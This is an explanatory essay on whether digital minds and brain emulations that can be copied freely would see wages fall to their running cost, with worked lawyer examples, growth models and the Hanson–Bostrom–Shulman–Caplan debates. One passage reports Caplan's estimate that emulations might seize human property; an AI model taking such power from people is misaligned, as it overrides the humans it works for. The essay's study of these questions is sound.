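# Limiting the copying of digital minds so that they can live above subsistence

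## What copying a digital mind means, and what the claim says

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose welfare matters for its own sake. Nobody has shown that such minds are possible. If they are, they would be software, so anyone who holds the file could start a second mind for the price of the hardware it runs on. Since the 1990s a small group of economists and philosophers has asked how this would affect the minds. They usually answer that unrestricted copying would leave them poor, each earning just enough to pay for its own computer. Some conclude that society must limit copying if digital minds are to live well.

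### Emulations

Much of this literature is about emulations, which are digital minds that engineers would make by scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. Older texts call them "uploads" or "ems". Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how this might work. Researchers first learn how the small units of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) behave, until they can predict how each one changes when its neighbours act on it. They then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, they run all the unit models together on a computer. If the models are good enough, the whole should respond to a question or a sight as the original person would. Researchers could do this without understanding how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to the way a programmer who knows a program's language can move it to a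 new machine without knowing how the program works.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates emulation from simulation by the cause of the behaviour. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target, but an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Because it reproduces the internal causes, an emulation would also have the person's skills, including those nobody ever wrote down, which would make it very valuable to an employer.

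No one is close to emulating a person. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model based on that diagram to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, found large gaps in the announcement. The diagram does not contain the strength of individual synapses or the way they change with learning, and Eon's engineers had to construct the link from neurons to muscles themselves. By mid-October 2026 the company had published no peer-reviewed account. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and that researchers have fully checked 104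 of its 16,000 or so neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Hanson's scenario had emulations arriving before human-level AI, and that order looks less likely now than it did in 1994. His reasoning about copies is still relevant because much of it applies to any digital mind that can be copied and put to work.

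### Copies and clans

A copy is a second running instance of a digital mind. A technician reads out the state of the first instance and writes it into new hardware. The two minds start with the same memories, skills and opinions, then grow apart as they have different experiences. All the copies that descend from one original form a clan. A saved file takes up storage but does no work and has no experiences until someone runs it, so it does not count as a copy here.

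Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) acknowledge in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that it is unclear whether a fresh copy counts as a new person. The economics doesn't depend on the answer, because two instances need two sets of hardware and can do two jobs either way. Bostrom and Shulman are firmer about welfare. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so a thousand miserable copies would amount to a thousand times the misery even if they were identical. For property and relationships, Hanson makes the simplifying assumption that the original keeps its possessions, spouse and job while the copy starts from scratch, which would be hard for a copy that remembers having them.

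Unlike a child, a copy can start work at once. A baby takes nine months to arrive and then needs about two decades of food and schooling before it can support itself. A copy of a trained contract lawyer (Hanson's example) already has the lawyer's training, and it can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Human populations grow slowly even when people want large families. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children a family for a century. At that rate, with generations of twenty-five years, a population still takes more than a decade to double. The number of emulations could double as fast as factories could double the hardware, provided somebody paid for it. Copies could also be short-lived. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes an employer who saves a worker's state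 at a moment of peak alertness, starts a copy of that state whenever a short task comes up, and deletes the copy when the task is done.

### Malthus's principle, running cost and rent

The economic worry goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that population grows as long as ordinary people earn more than subsistence, meaning what it takes to stay alive and raise enough children to replace themselves. Above that level, couples marry earlier and more of their children live. But the land does not grow with the population, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall until families are back at subsistence and growth stops. A better plough raises incomes for a while, but the population then grows until people are as poor as before. An economy is in the Malthusian condition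 when its population has grown until the typical worker earns only subsistence. Since Malthus wrote, incomes in much of the world have risen far above that level. Hanson, who accepts the Malthusian logic for the long run, points out that the rise has lasted only about a dozen generations.

For a digital mind, subsistence is its running cost: what it takes to keep one copy running, chiefly hardware, energy and cooling. Rent, in the economist's sense, has nothing to do with housing. It is income beyond what it takes to keep a worker or a resource in use, so a copy's rent is its wage minus its running cost:

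rent = *w* − *c*

where *w* is the wage and *c* the running cost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a copy earns five dollars an hour and costs one dollar an hour to run. The rent is four dollars, and whoever can collect some of it has a reason to start another copy. More copies compete for the same work and the wage drops to four dollars, then three. Copying stops paying only when *w* has come down to *c* and the rent is gone. In Shulman's 2010 version the two meet somewhere in between, because the demand for computers pushes up the price of hardware while wages fall. Either way the copy ends up with nothing to spare.

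Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware (Shulman and Bostrom take this estimate from Hanson), so it makes sense to compare wages with running costs only for minds running at the same speed. The wage would probably settle a little above running cost. Hanson told Gizmodo that it must also cover each copy's share of the cost of training and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job.

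### Two claims that are easy to run together

A copying limit is any rule that restricts how many copies someone may make, how fast, or on what conditions. The view that digital minds need such a limit in order to live well contains two separate claims:

- The wage claim: without a copying limit, the wages of digital minds fall to running cost.
- The welfare claim: without a copying limit, the welfare of digital minds cannot be good.

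The wage claim is a prediction about prices, so an economist could argue for it, or test it if emulations existed, without any opinion on what it is like to be an emulation. The welfare claim requires a standard for judging lives. The usual standard is the neutral level, the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. A life is worth living if its welfare is above that level and not worth living if it is below.

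The welfare claim follows from the wage claim only if a mind that earns just its running cost cannot have a good life. This is much less obvious for software than for human beings, for whom subsistence has meant hunger, cold, disease and dead children. A digital mind does not age, starve slowly on short rations or suffer from pollution, and much of what it wants may cost little to supply inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom add that designers could build minds whose pleasures do not fade through boredom and tolerance as ours do. This applies mainly to minds designed from scratch, because an emulation starts with a human psychology, including boredom, though its keepers might be able to edit some of it.

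A high income also doesn't guarantee a digital mind a good life. An owner might pay a copy well and still delete it after a week to make room for a newer edition. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure towards such turnover, and they suggest that dying young may be an especially serious loss for a mind that could have run for centuries. A mind might also be built in a way that makes it miserable however much it is paid. A limit on copying that raised wages would fix neither problem, so even if a limit is necessary for good lives, it might not be sufficient.

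In Hanson's account, the original in effect decides whether a copy's life is worth living. She agrees to be copied because she thinks the copy would find it better to have existed than not. Hanson expects the clans that multiply fastest to come from people who value life even when it is hard. The economist Bryan Caplan, criticising Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* on Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such people might be content on very little. Bostrom and Shulman want AI systems that would approve of having been created, but they also say we should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve, because someone could engineer the approval. A worker's willingness is therefore evidence that her life is above the neutral level, but rather weak evidence when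 the market has selected her for it.

The word "cannot" makes the welfare claim strong. A single workable arrangement under which freely copied minds live well would refute it, even if the wage claim is true. The weaker claim that good lives are unlikely under free copying is easier to defend and would still give lawmakers a reason to act.

### Who has argued what

Hanson accepts the wage claim but denies that it describes a disaster. He argues that total wealth would rise as wages fell, and that people who choose many poorer copies over one richer self are like parents who give up leisure and money for children. He would rather tax copies than forbid them. Shulman reached the same conclusion about wages in 2010, and warned that a country that regulated copying could lose out to one that did not.

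Shulman and Bostrom favour regulating the copying of digital minds, but not simply because low wages make for bad lives. In 2020 they wrote that copying could drive wages towards "machine subsistence levels". They worried mainly that humans and obsolete digital minds might be unable to survive on such pay, and that no welfare system could keep up with the claims on it. They defended limits by arguing that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris, societies would restrict the rate. In 2023 they wrote that AI reproduction "must be regulated" to prevent the creation of minds without adequately good lives, because firms and states may lack a parent's sympathies. The dangers they named were bad treatment and bad constitution, not low wages. They put these propositions forward "very tentatively" and said that they were not ready to endorse them officially. The full argument,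 from free copying to low wages to bad lives to the need for a limit, therefore draws on several texts, and the step from low wages to bad lives is the one Shulman and Bostrom have defended least.

### Whether emulations have welfare at all

The wage claim would still hold if emulations felt nothing. Shulman started in 2010 from the premise that emulations could replace human workers in almost any cognitive task whether or not they have mental states, and the competition among them would be the same. The welfare claim would fail, because if a copy's life cannot go well or badly for it, its poverty is not a misfortune, except perhaps for the humans who have to compete with it.

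Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the computations a system carries out and not on its material. They name two philosophers whose views they reject. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his example, a man who follows rules for shuffling Chinese symbols could give perfect answers without knowing any Chinese. Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Block's machine is not much like an emulation, which by definition works through the same internal steps as the brain. Searle's objection does apply to emulations, since he thought that even a program that modelled every neuron would understand nothing. Bostrom and Shulman also set aside integrated information theory, which ties consciousness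 to a system's physical causal structure. They count it against the theory that two systems with the same psychology could differ enormously in how conscious they are.

A digital mind may be able to have welfare without being conscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that some accounts grant moral status without consciousness. They also note that a goal-directed program could have preferences whether or not it has feelings, which matters if a good life consists in satisfied preferences. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an emulation feels anything, but he thought many would believe it did, since it would have to act exactly as if it were feeling.

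## How copying drives wages down to running cost

The wage claim goes back to Hanson's 1994 essay. He argues that if copying is fast, cheap and painless, and enough emulations want to copy themselves, can afford to and have permission, their number could grow far faster than their total wealth, and wealth per head would drop quickly. He argues this through the example of an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself.

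### The lawyer's decision

Someone offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer. Hanson first assumes she doesn't care whether the world contains more minds like her, so she considers only the copy's interests. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends largely on what contract lawyers earn, since the copy could work as one. If its wages, plus interest on whatever money it starts out with, would cover some minimum standard of living, she says yes.

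The offer might instead be a loan for the hardware, which the copy, already trained, would repay from its wages. The lawyer may still agree if wages are far enough above her minimum to cover the repayments. Hanson adds in a footnote that the original could provide the money herself, and that the contract might share the risk as in a joint investment.

A digital mind may enjoy the company of her copies, and she may resent competing with them for work. These feelings lower or raise the minimum income at which she would agree to be copied, but there is still some such minimum, and she keeps making copies as long as the expected wage is above it.

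Many emulations, perhaps most, might refuse to reason like this, but Hanson thinks their refusal would hardly affect the wage. A human lawyer who will work for half the usual fee does little to other lawyers' earnings, because she can take only so many clients, whereas an emulated lawyer can copy herself and take all of them. The wage therefore falls to near the lowest pay that any one capable lawyer would accept for her copies. Hanson writes that "even a few such uploads" would be enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire effectively to keep their wages high.

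By this time the profession has grown a great deal, since clients buy more legal work when it is cheap. But many of the lawyers who were there at the start have lost their jobs, because they want more than the going wage and a copy will do the work for less. A large fraction of working lawyers are now copies of one person.

Hanson doesn't expect wages to fall overnight, or equally fast in every trade. New workers take time to learn a particular job, mostly by watching colleagues. Early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors. The copies in a huge clan also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work but may be an advantage in contract law, because a client who has dealt with one copy has a fair idea of what to expect from the next. Wages can fall even in a trade in which no emulation is trained. If the wage is high enough to cover the cost of learning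 the trade, someone can borrow the money and make copies to learn it.

### A worked example

Some invented figures make it possible to follow the wage down. Suppose that 1,000 contract lawyers are at work and earn 200 dollars an hour, and that the wage depends on their number *N* like this:

*w* = 200 × (*N* / 1,000)^(−1/2)

Each time the number of lawyers quadruples, the wage halves. Running a copy costs $2 an hour, half for hardware and half for energy and cooling. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects this even split for efficient hardware. For simplicity, each copy does paid work every hour it runs.

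When the first copy starts work, the hourly wage falls by ten cents, to 199.90 dollars. The copy earns almost 198 dollars an hour more than it costs to run. The thousand lawyers already at work, including the original, each lose ten cents an hour, or about 100 dollars in total, but whoever decides to make the copy bears at most ten cents of that loss. The same incentive leads to a second copy, and then a third.

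| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage (dollars) | Rent per copy (dollars an hour) | Wages of all lawyers together (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 198 | 200,000 |
| 16,000 | 50 | 48 | 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 18 | 2 million |
| 625,000 | 8 | 6 | 5 million |
| 1.6 million | 5 | 3 | 8 million |
| 10 million | 2 | 0 | 20 million |

Copying stops at 10 million lawyers, when the wage has fallen to the running cost. Each lawyer now earns a hundredth of the old wage, but there are ten thousand times as many of them, so together they earn a hundred times as much. If the authorities had enforced a limit of 100,000 copies, the wage would have stopped falling at 20 dollars, with a rent of 18 dollars on every copy.

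How much total earnings grow depends on the demand curve. If the wage halved with every doubling of the number of lawyers, copying would stop at 100,000, and the lawyers as a group would earn no more than at the start. The wage would still fall to the running cost of 2 dollars, because demand in this simple setting affects how many copies are made but not what each one finally earns.

Suppose each copy buys its hardware with an interest-free loan of 10,000 dollars, and the hardware lasts 10,000 hours, a cost of a dollar an hour. The first copy has about 199 dollars an hour left after paying for energy and cooling, so it repays the loan after about fifty hours of work. At a wage of 20 dollars an hour, repayment takes about 530 hours. At 2 dollars an hour, it takes all 10,000 hours, so the copy clears its debt just as the hardware wears out.

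Competition over pay favors copies that run for the fewest unpaid hours, because a copy's wage must also cover the cost of running while it rests. If running costs 2 dollars an hour, a copy that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen at the same speed must earn 6 dollars per working hour to break even. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only 2. Hanson pointed to this threefold saving in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview with Gizmodo's science site io9, and concluded that most workers would be short-lived copies. He thought it might also be affordable to retire such a copy to a slow, cheap life of leisure.

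### Selection for minds that accept low pay

The lawyer's minimum wage has been fixed so far, but minds differ in the wage they would accept, and copying magnifies the differences. Suppose three emulated lawyers would agree to copies at minimum wages of 50, 20 and 5 dollars an hour. The first stops making copies when 16,000 lawyers are at work, the second at 100,000, and the third at 1.6 million. By then, nearly every lawyer is a copy of the third and shares her view of what makes a life acceptable.

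Hanson argues that, in general, the values of the few originals with the most extreme attitudes would soon dominate among emulations. He measures pay per unit of output, so the emulation that wins the work need not have the lowest hourly rate. A lawyer who charges 6 dollars an hour and drafts four contracts in that time beats one who charges 2 dollars and drafts one, because each contract costs 1.50 dollars instead of 2.

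Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable candidates with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Someone might also try to change an emulation's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved state after each attempt. Hanson says he doesn't advocate this, but he expects somebody would do it if it worked. He suspects it would be unnecessary, because human values already vary so much.

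Hanson distinguishes two limits at which the number of emulations could stop growing and wages could stop falling. Growth reaches a values limit when almost no capable, versatile emulation thinks copies are worth making at the current wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when emulations cannot live on less, because a lower standard of living would damage their work so much that they could no longer afford even that standard.

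Hanson agrees that if values stayed as they are now, growth would stop at a values limit, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. In the example, if every lawyer insisted on 20 dollars, copying would stop at 100,000 without any law. But this would last only until somebody made an emulation of a capable lawyer who would take 19. Selection for willingness to work for less is slow among ordinary humans, partly because children often reject their parents' values. A copy starts with all its original's values, and copies can multiply much faster than families, so Hanson expects selection to wear the values limit away.

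Hanson argues that over many rounds of copying, the clans that gain ground are those that earn the best long-run return on everything they spend, whether on new copies, new skills or leisure. Emulations who copied themselves recklessly because they liked having copies would grow numerous for a time and then lose out. He therefore does not expect emulations to end up as poor as possible. They would keep whatever rest and comfort they need to work well, but not what he calls "frills".

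### Why the wage might stay somewhat above running cost

The wage that Hanson described to io9, with its allowances for training and for a second competitor, can be written as

*w* = *c* + *T*/*n* + *m*

where *c* is the running cost, *T* the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* the number of trained copies, and *m* the margin that draws in the second competitor. If *w* is an hourly wage, *T* has to be spread over the hours that each copy works.

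Suppose training one emulated lawyer costs a million dollars and each copy works for 10,000 hours. If she never makes a copy, her training adds 100 dollars an hour to the wage she needs. Spread over 10,000 copies, it adds one cent. In a speciality with work for only twenty copies, it adds 5 dollars, more than twice the running cost. So rare skills would still earn a higher wage, but the extra money would go to whoever paid for the training. The margin *m* matters for a similar reason, since a second clan will not pay to train a lawyer if it expects a price war to keep it from recovering the cost. Until a second clan enters, the only clan with a trained lawyer can charge what it likes.

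In the 2016 book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 competing humans and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. In the example, that means wages of at most 8 dollars an hour and at least 625,000 lawyers. According to a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, this result assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

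According to the same passage, copying also removes the extra pay that people now get for being clever, healthy or good-looking, because such workers are no longer scarce. If an emulated lawyer costs no more to run than an emulated janitor, the two earn about the same, apart from differences due to training, and employers hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. This makes wages much more equal, but not necessarily wealth.

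Others have put wages at less than four times running cost. Bayesian Investor, in a review of *The Age of Em* (2016), guessed that a typical emulation would earn about 10 per cent above subsistence. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that there could be no gap, because some mind would offer all its earnings for any free computing time in order to keep running, and any copy that earned a surplus would lose its job to an identical copy willing to work for slightly less.

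Hanson replied that clans pay for training and marketing in return for a share of their members' wages, and that contracts would bar members from taking jobs that pay too little. He argued that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. The commenter doubted that a copy facing deletion would keep to the contract, and thought that a single defector could wipe out the margin. Hanson is right that nobody will train the next generation of lawyers unless somebody can recover the cost, but the commenter is right that such a contract needs an enforcer. The dispute makes little difference to the copy's own income, because Hanson is mainly defending the clan's share. The estimates run from 2 to 8 dollars an hour, compared with a starting wage of 200.

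### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom reaches a similar result in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), without relying on emulations in particular. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, there is little regulation, and property rights are strong. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to live on, while the owners of capital receive all the income. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, suggesting in an excerpt on Afflictor that customers may still pay extra for human athletes, artists or leaders, as they now do for handmade goods.

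The guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that smart machines will always complement human workers and raise the pay of those who work well with them. A doctor whose machine makes the diagnoses might earn more as a coach and confidante to wealthy patients. This argument is reasonable for machines that do only part of a job, but it is weaker for an emulation of the same doctor, who can do the coaching too.

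Bostrom explains population growth differently from Hanson. He considers a case in which each new mind receives resources from a common pool. The minds most inclined to multiply take a growing share of the pool, until the population has used it up. He thinks this would eventually happen among humans too, but much faster among programs. It need not happen if new minds receive their resources from their parents instead.

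Requiring each parent to pay for its own copies stops anyone from multiplying at a stranger's expense and lets property owners keep what they own, but it does little for wages. In Hanson's example, the lawyer's copy borrows money and repays it, so it takes nothing from a common pool or from her savings. The copy still competes for work, and the wage still falls to 2 dollars. This rule would protect wages only if parents had to give each copy much more than its hardware, as some endowment proposals would require.

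### Caplan's criticism

Bryan Caplan is the best-known critic of *The Age of Em* among economists, but he accepts its result about wages. After a conversation with Hanson, he summed up their common ground on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that a growing population makes people richer, partly because it produces more ideas. In Caplan's version, intelligent machines are cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers, so wages for both fall to subsistence. Humans still live well because they own the land, the capital and the machines. Caplan added that if machines have no mental states, they don't consume wages, just as his toaster doesn't eat bread.

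Bryan Caplan's main complaint about Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* concerns the kind of person who gets copied. He wrote on Econlib that the whole analysis depends on this and that no simple standard theory settles it. He thought that if employers copied the most robot-like people and kept them as slaves, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that workers have varied a great deal in the past without becoming unrecognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees in rich countries today put up with more ranking and open dominance than most foragers would have. He argued that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than we are and still resemble us. He also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and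 Caplan reported that they were only 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, Hanson recounted and got 63 per cent by Caplan's own verdicts, or 31 per cent excluding disagreements that came from Caplan's picture of emulations as robot-like. He asked for any research showing that robot-like workers are the most productive in modern jobs, and said he had found none while writing the book.

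Hanson has the stronger argument on that point, since he had read the studies of productivity and Caplan had cited nothing. But the dispute makes little difference to the wage claim. Robot-like workers are the ones who would agree to be copied at low pay, so if Caplan is right about them, wages fall to running cost sooner.

Caplan asked why owners would pay emulations at all when they could threaten them with pain. Hanson replied that threats seem useful only for routine physical work, and that the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that the research covers workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they worked quickly and well in fear of their lives. He argued that harsh quotas usually backfire because a slave-owner doesn't know what each slave can do and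 ends up punishing people for failing at the impossible. The owner of a thousand identical copies would know what each copy could do.

One example from the Soviet Union doesn't show that terror makes lawyers do their best work. Hanson also made an economic argument to io9, that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence and that, in the past, high wages attracted slavers. The lawyer example supports this. With 10 million lawyers, a slave-owner would gain nothing by taking a copy's wage, since the copy needs all of it to run, but under a limit of 100,000 the owner would gain 18 dollars an hour. A copying limit would make owning copies more profitable, so it would need to come with a law against owning them.

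Caplan's other economic objection is to Hanson's prediction that an economy of emulations would double in size every month or so. Caplan sees hundreds of possible bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million even if emulations exist. Hanson answered that similar doubts would once have applied to the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. I think this disagreement affects only how long the wage takes to fall.

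As in Shulman's version, a hardware shortage would not make the copies richer. If factories could build only enough machines for 100,000 lawyers, the wage would stay at 20 dollars, but backers would bid up hardware rents until running a copy also cost 20 dollars. The owners of the machines would collect the extra rent.

### The weakest premise

Hanson's starting conditional has three parts that someone might deny: that emulations would be willing to copy themselves, could get the money to do so, and would have permission.

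Emulations don't have to want a larger population for copying to increase it. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's rejoinder on Econlib, pointed out that human populations grow because people want sex and families, and asked why emulations would want there to be as many emulations as possible. But a lender wants a return, and the lawyer only has to lack a strong objection to being copied. Some originals might not even care how the copy fares. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next guide, expected it to be easy to find egoists who don't identify with their copies and would agree to almost anything on their behalf. The argument needs only a few capable people in each trade who don't strongly object to being copied or don't care how their copies fare. It would fail if the first emulations were few enough to agree to stay scarce, which is why the 2016 book's thousand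 scanned humans matter.

Loans depend more on institutions. Hanson says a large part of emulations' wages could go to lenders only if emulations competed with one another and the law was permissive. He suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose clan includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the clan as a whole. Lenders must also trust that emulations will keep respecting human property. Caplan calculated on Econlib that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass in that time. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" of safety.

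Even without lenders, the first copies could be funded from wages, since an emulated lawyer earning 200 dollars an hour could save the price of a second machine in about fifty hours. Credit matters more as the wage falls. At 4 dollars an hour, repaying a loan for the machine takes a third of the machine's life, and at 2.10 dollars it takes nine-tenths. A lender who expects some copies to default, or who wants interest, will stop lending well before the wage reaches 2 dollars. Poor access to loans would therefore leave the wage somewhat above running cost, but still far below 200 dollars.

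Permission is the weakest of the three, because governments can withhold it. Hanson told io9 that he assumed lightly regulated markets partly because they are easier to analyse. In 1994 he already thought voters might demand a ban on copying, but he expected the ban to fail because people might copy themselves in secret and, without a world government or strong treaties, some country would allow it. In 2016 he still thought strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but said it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

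Secret copying threatens wages less than legal copying, which can bring them down even if only a few minds are willing to be copied. With lawyers limited to 100,000, a thousand illegal copies would lower the wage from 20 dollars to about 19.90. Halving it would take 300,000 illegal copies, and whoever ran them would have to supply the hardware, power and cooling and find clients who don't check whether the copies are legal.

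A country that permits copying is a much bigger problem. Contract lawyers can work from anywhere, so if one such country runs 10 million of them and other countries let their firms hire them, the wage falls to 2 dollars everywhere. To prevent this, countries with a limit would have to keep out the work of foreign copies as well as restrict their own, and their firms would pay ten times as much for legal advice as competitors abroad.

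## Growth models in which workers can be manufactured

In the lawyer example, only lawyers multiply, and their wage falls because each additional contract is worth less to clients. If every kind of worker multiplied at once, the new lawyers would have new engineers, shopkeepers and doctors as clients, and each trade would create work for the others. A million extra people of all trades would be like a new city, and wages are no lower in big cities than in small ones.

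Economists use a production function to work out whether wages would still fall. This formula gives an economy's total output from its labour, machinery and other inputs. Economists usually assume that competition sets the wage at the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker.

### Hanson's model of 2001

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), changed the standard model of growth just enough to let in machines that can do human work. Output *Y* is

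*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Hanson makes the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Labour is a sum:

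*L* = *H* + *U*

where *H* is human workers and *U* is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson names uploads as one way of getting such machines. Ordinary computers make human workers more productive, but each unit of *U* simply adds another worker.

Both kinds of computer have the same price per unit, *P*, which falls steadily. Anyone who holds a computer for a year gives up the interest on its price and also loses value as newer ones get cheaper, so the computer has to earn

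*P* × (interest rate + yearly rate at which *P* falls)

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and the price of a machine worker halves every two years, a fall of about 35 per cent a year, the machine must earn 40 per cent of its price each year to be worth building. At a price of a million dollars it must earn $400,000 a year, so nobody builds one if a person will do the job for $40,000. The interest rate and dollar figures here are invented. At this stage cheaper computers raise human wages, because they increase output while the number of workers stays the same.

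Once the price falls to 100,000 dollars, a machine worker costs exactly what a person earns. From then on, investors build machine workers whenever the wage is above their cost, so the wage falls with the price of computers. Two years later, a machine costs 50,000 dollars, and humans and machines both earn 20,000.

Hanson illustrates the effect of machine workers on growth with values he considers conservative: exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, and a computer price that halves every two years. Without machine workers, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every eighteen months. Wages nevertheless halve every two years, because the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months and so grows faster than output.

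These growth rates are the least reliable part of the paper. To show that they were not absurd, Hanson cited his own 1998 projection that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened. The wage result depends only on machines that can do everything a worker does and that factories can build as fast as anyone wants them, not on when growth speeds up.

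Humans and machines earn the same wage in the model. People who own a constant share of the capital still get richer, because their income grows with output. A copy that owns nothing earns only its wage, which equals the cost of its hardware from the day the first copy starts work. It never earns more than that, even briefly, because Hanson assumes that new machines are available immediately. The falling wage doesn't make the copy poorer relative to its needs, since its hardware gets cheaper at the same rate. But a copy that bought its machine on credit has to repay the loan as fast as the machine loses value, because its wage will have halved in two years.

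Hanson then has computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. A person earns the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between human and computer work, so if humans are three times as productive as computers there, they earn three times the machine wage. Human wages rise while humans still do most jobs. After that, they fall almost as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has an upper limit, and may go on rising if it has none.

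In another variant, human wages rise with output for as long as customers insist on human service for its own sake. The copies earn the cost of a computer in every version.

### Why more workers mean lower pay

Matthew Barnett separates two reasons for wages to fall in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a simpler function, *Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, in which the wage is

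*w* = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*

Since *a* is less than one, more labour lowers the wage. More capital or better technology raises it. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If the number of workers doubles and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 24 per cent. If it rises a hundredfold, the wage falls by 84 per cent, because a hundred workers now share the tools, roads and buildings that one worker had.

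Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. Railway owners would gain what workers lost. But the shortage of railways would not last if the new workers could also build them. In this example, doubling both workers and capital leaves the wage unchanged.

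His second reason, that the supply of land is fixed, is permanent. Adding a second Earth with the same people, machines and land as ours would double total output. But nobody can manufacture the land, so in practice workers and capital multiply on a fixed supply of it. If labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1, doubling workers and capital lowers the wage by 7 per cent. This effect is weak compared with the fall in the lawyer example, since halving the wage takes about a thousand times as much labour and capital.

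Copies use scarce resources by running, so copying raises their costs as well as lowering their wages. This can stop them from living well long before they have multiplied a thousandfold. Suppose that every worker is a copy, that the fixed input is energy rather than land, and that capital grows in step with the number of copies. Suppose also that hardware is free and that the energy to run a copy initially costs 1 per cent of its wage. With the same three exponents, copying stops being profitable when there are about fifteen times as many workers. The wage has then fallen by less than 40 per cent, but the price of energy has risen more than sixtyfold, so a copy spends its entire wage on energy.

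### What finally limits the number of copies

Energy is probably the hardest limit to escape. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work, leaves little room for improvement. If output needs both computing and power, and neither can replace the other, power limits how far the economy can grow. Land and materials also run short, but metal from old machines, unlike spent energy, can be reused.

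Better technology lets each unit of energy support more copies or more output, but Barnett argues that technology can't improve forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, wages fall to the least that any worker can live on. If all workers are human, that is enough to keep a person from starving, but with AGI it is the energy needed to run an AGI, which may be too little to feed a person.

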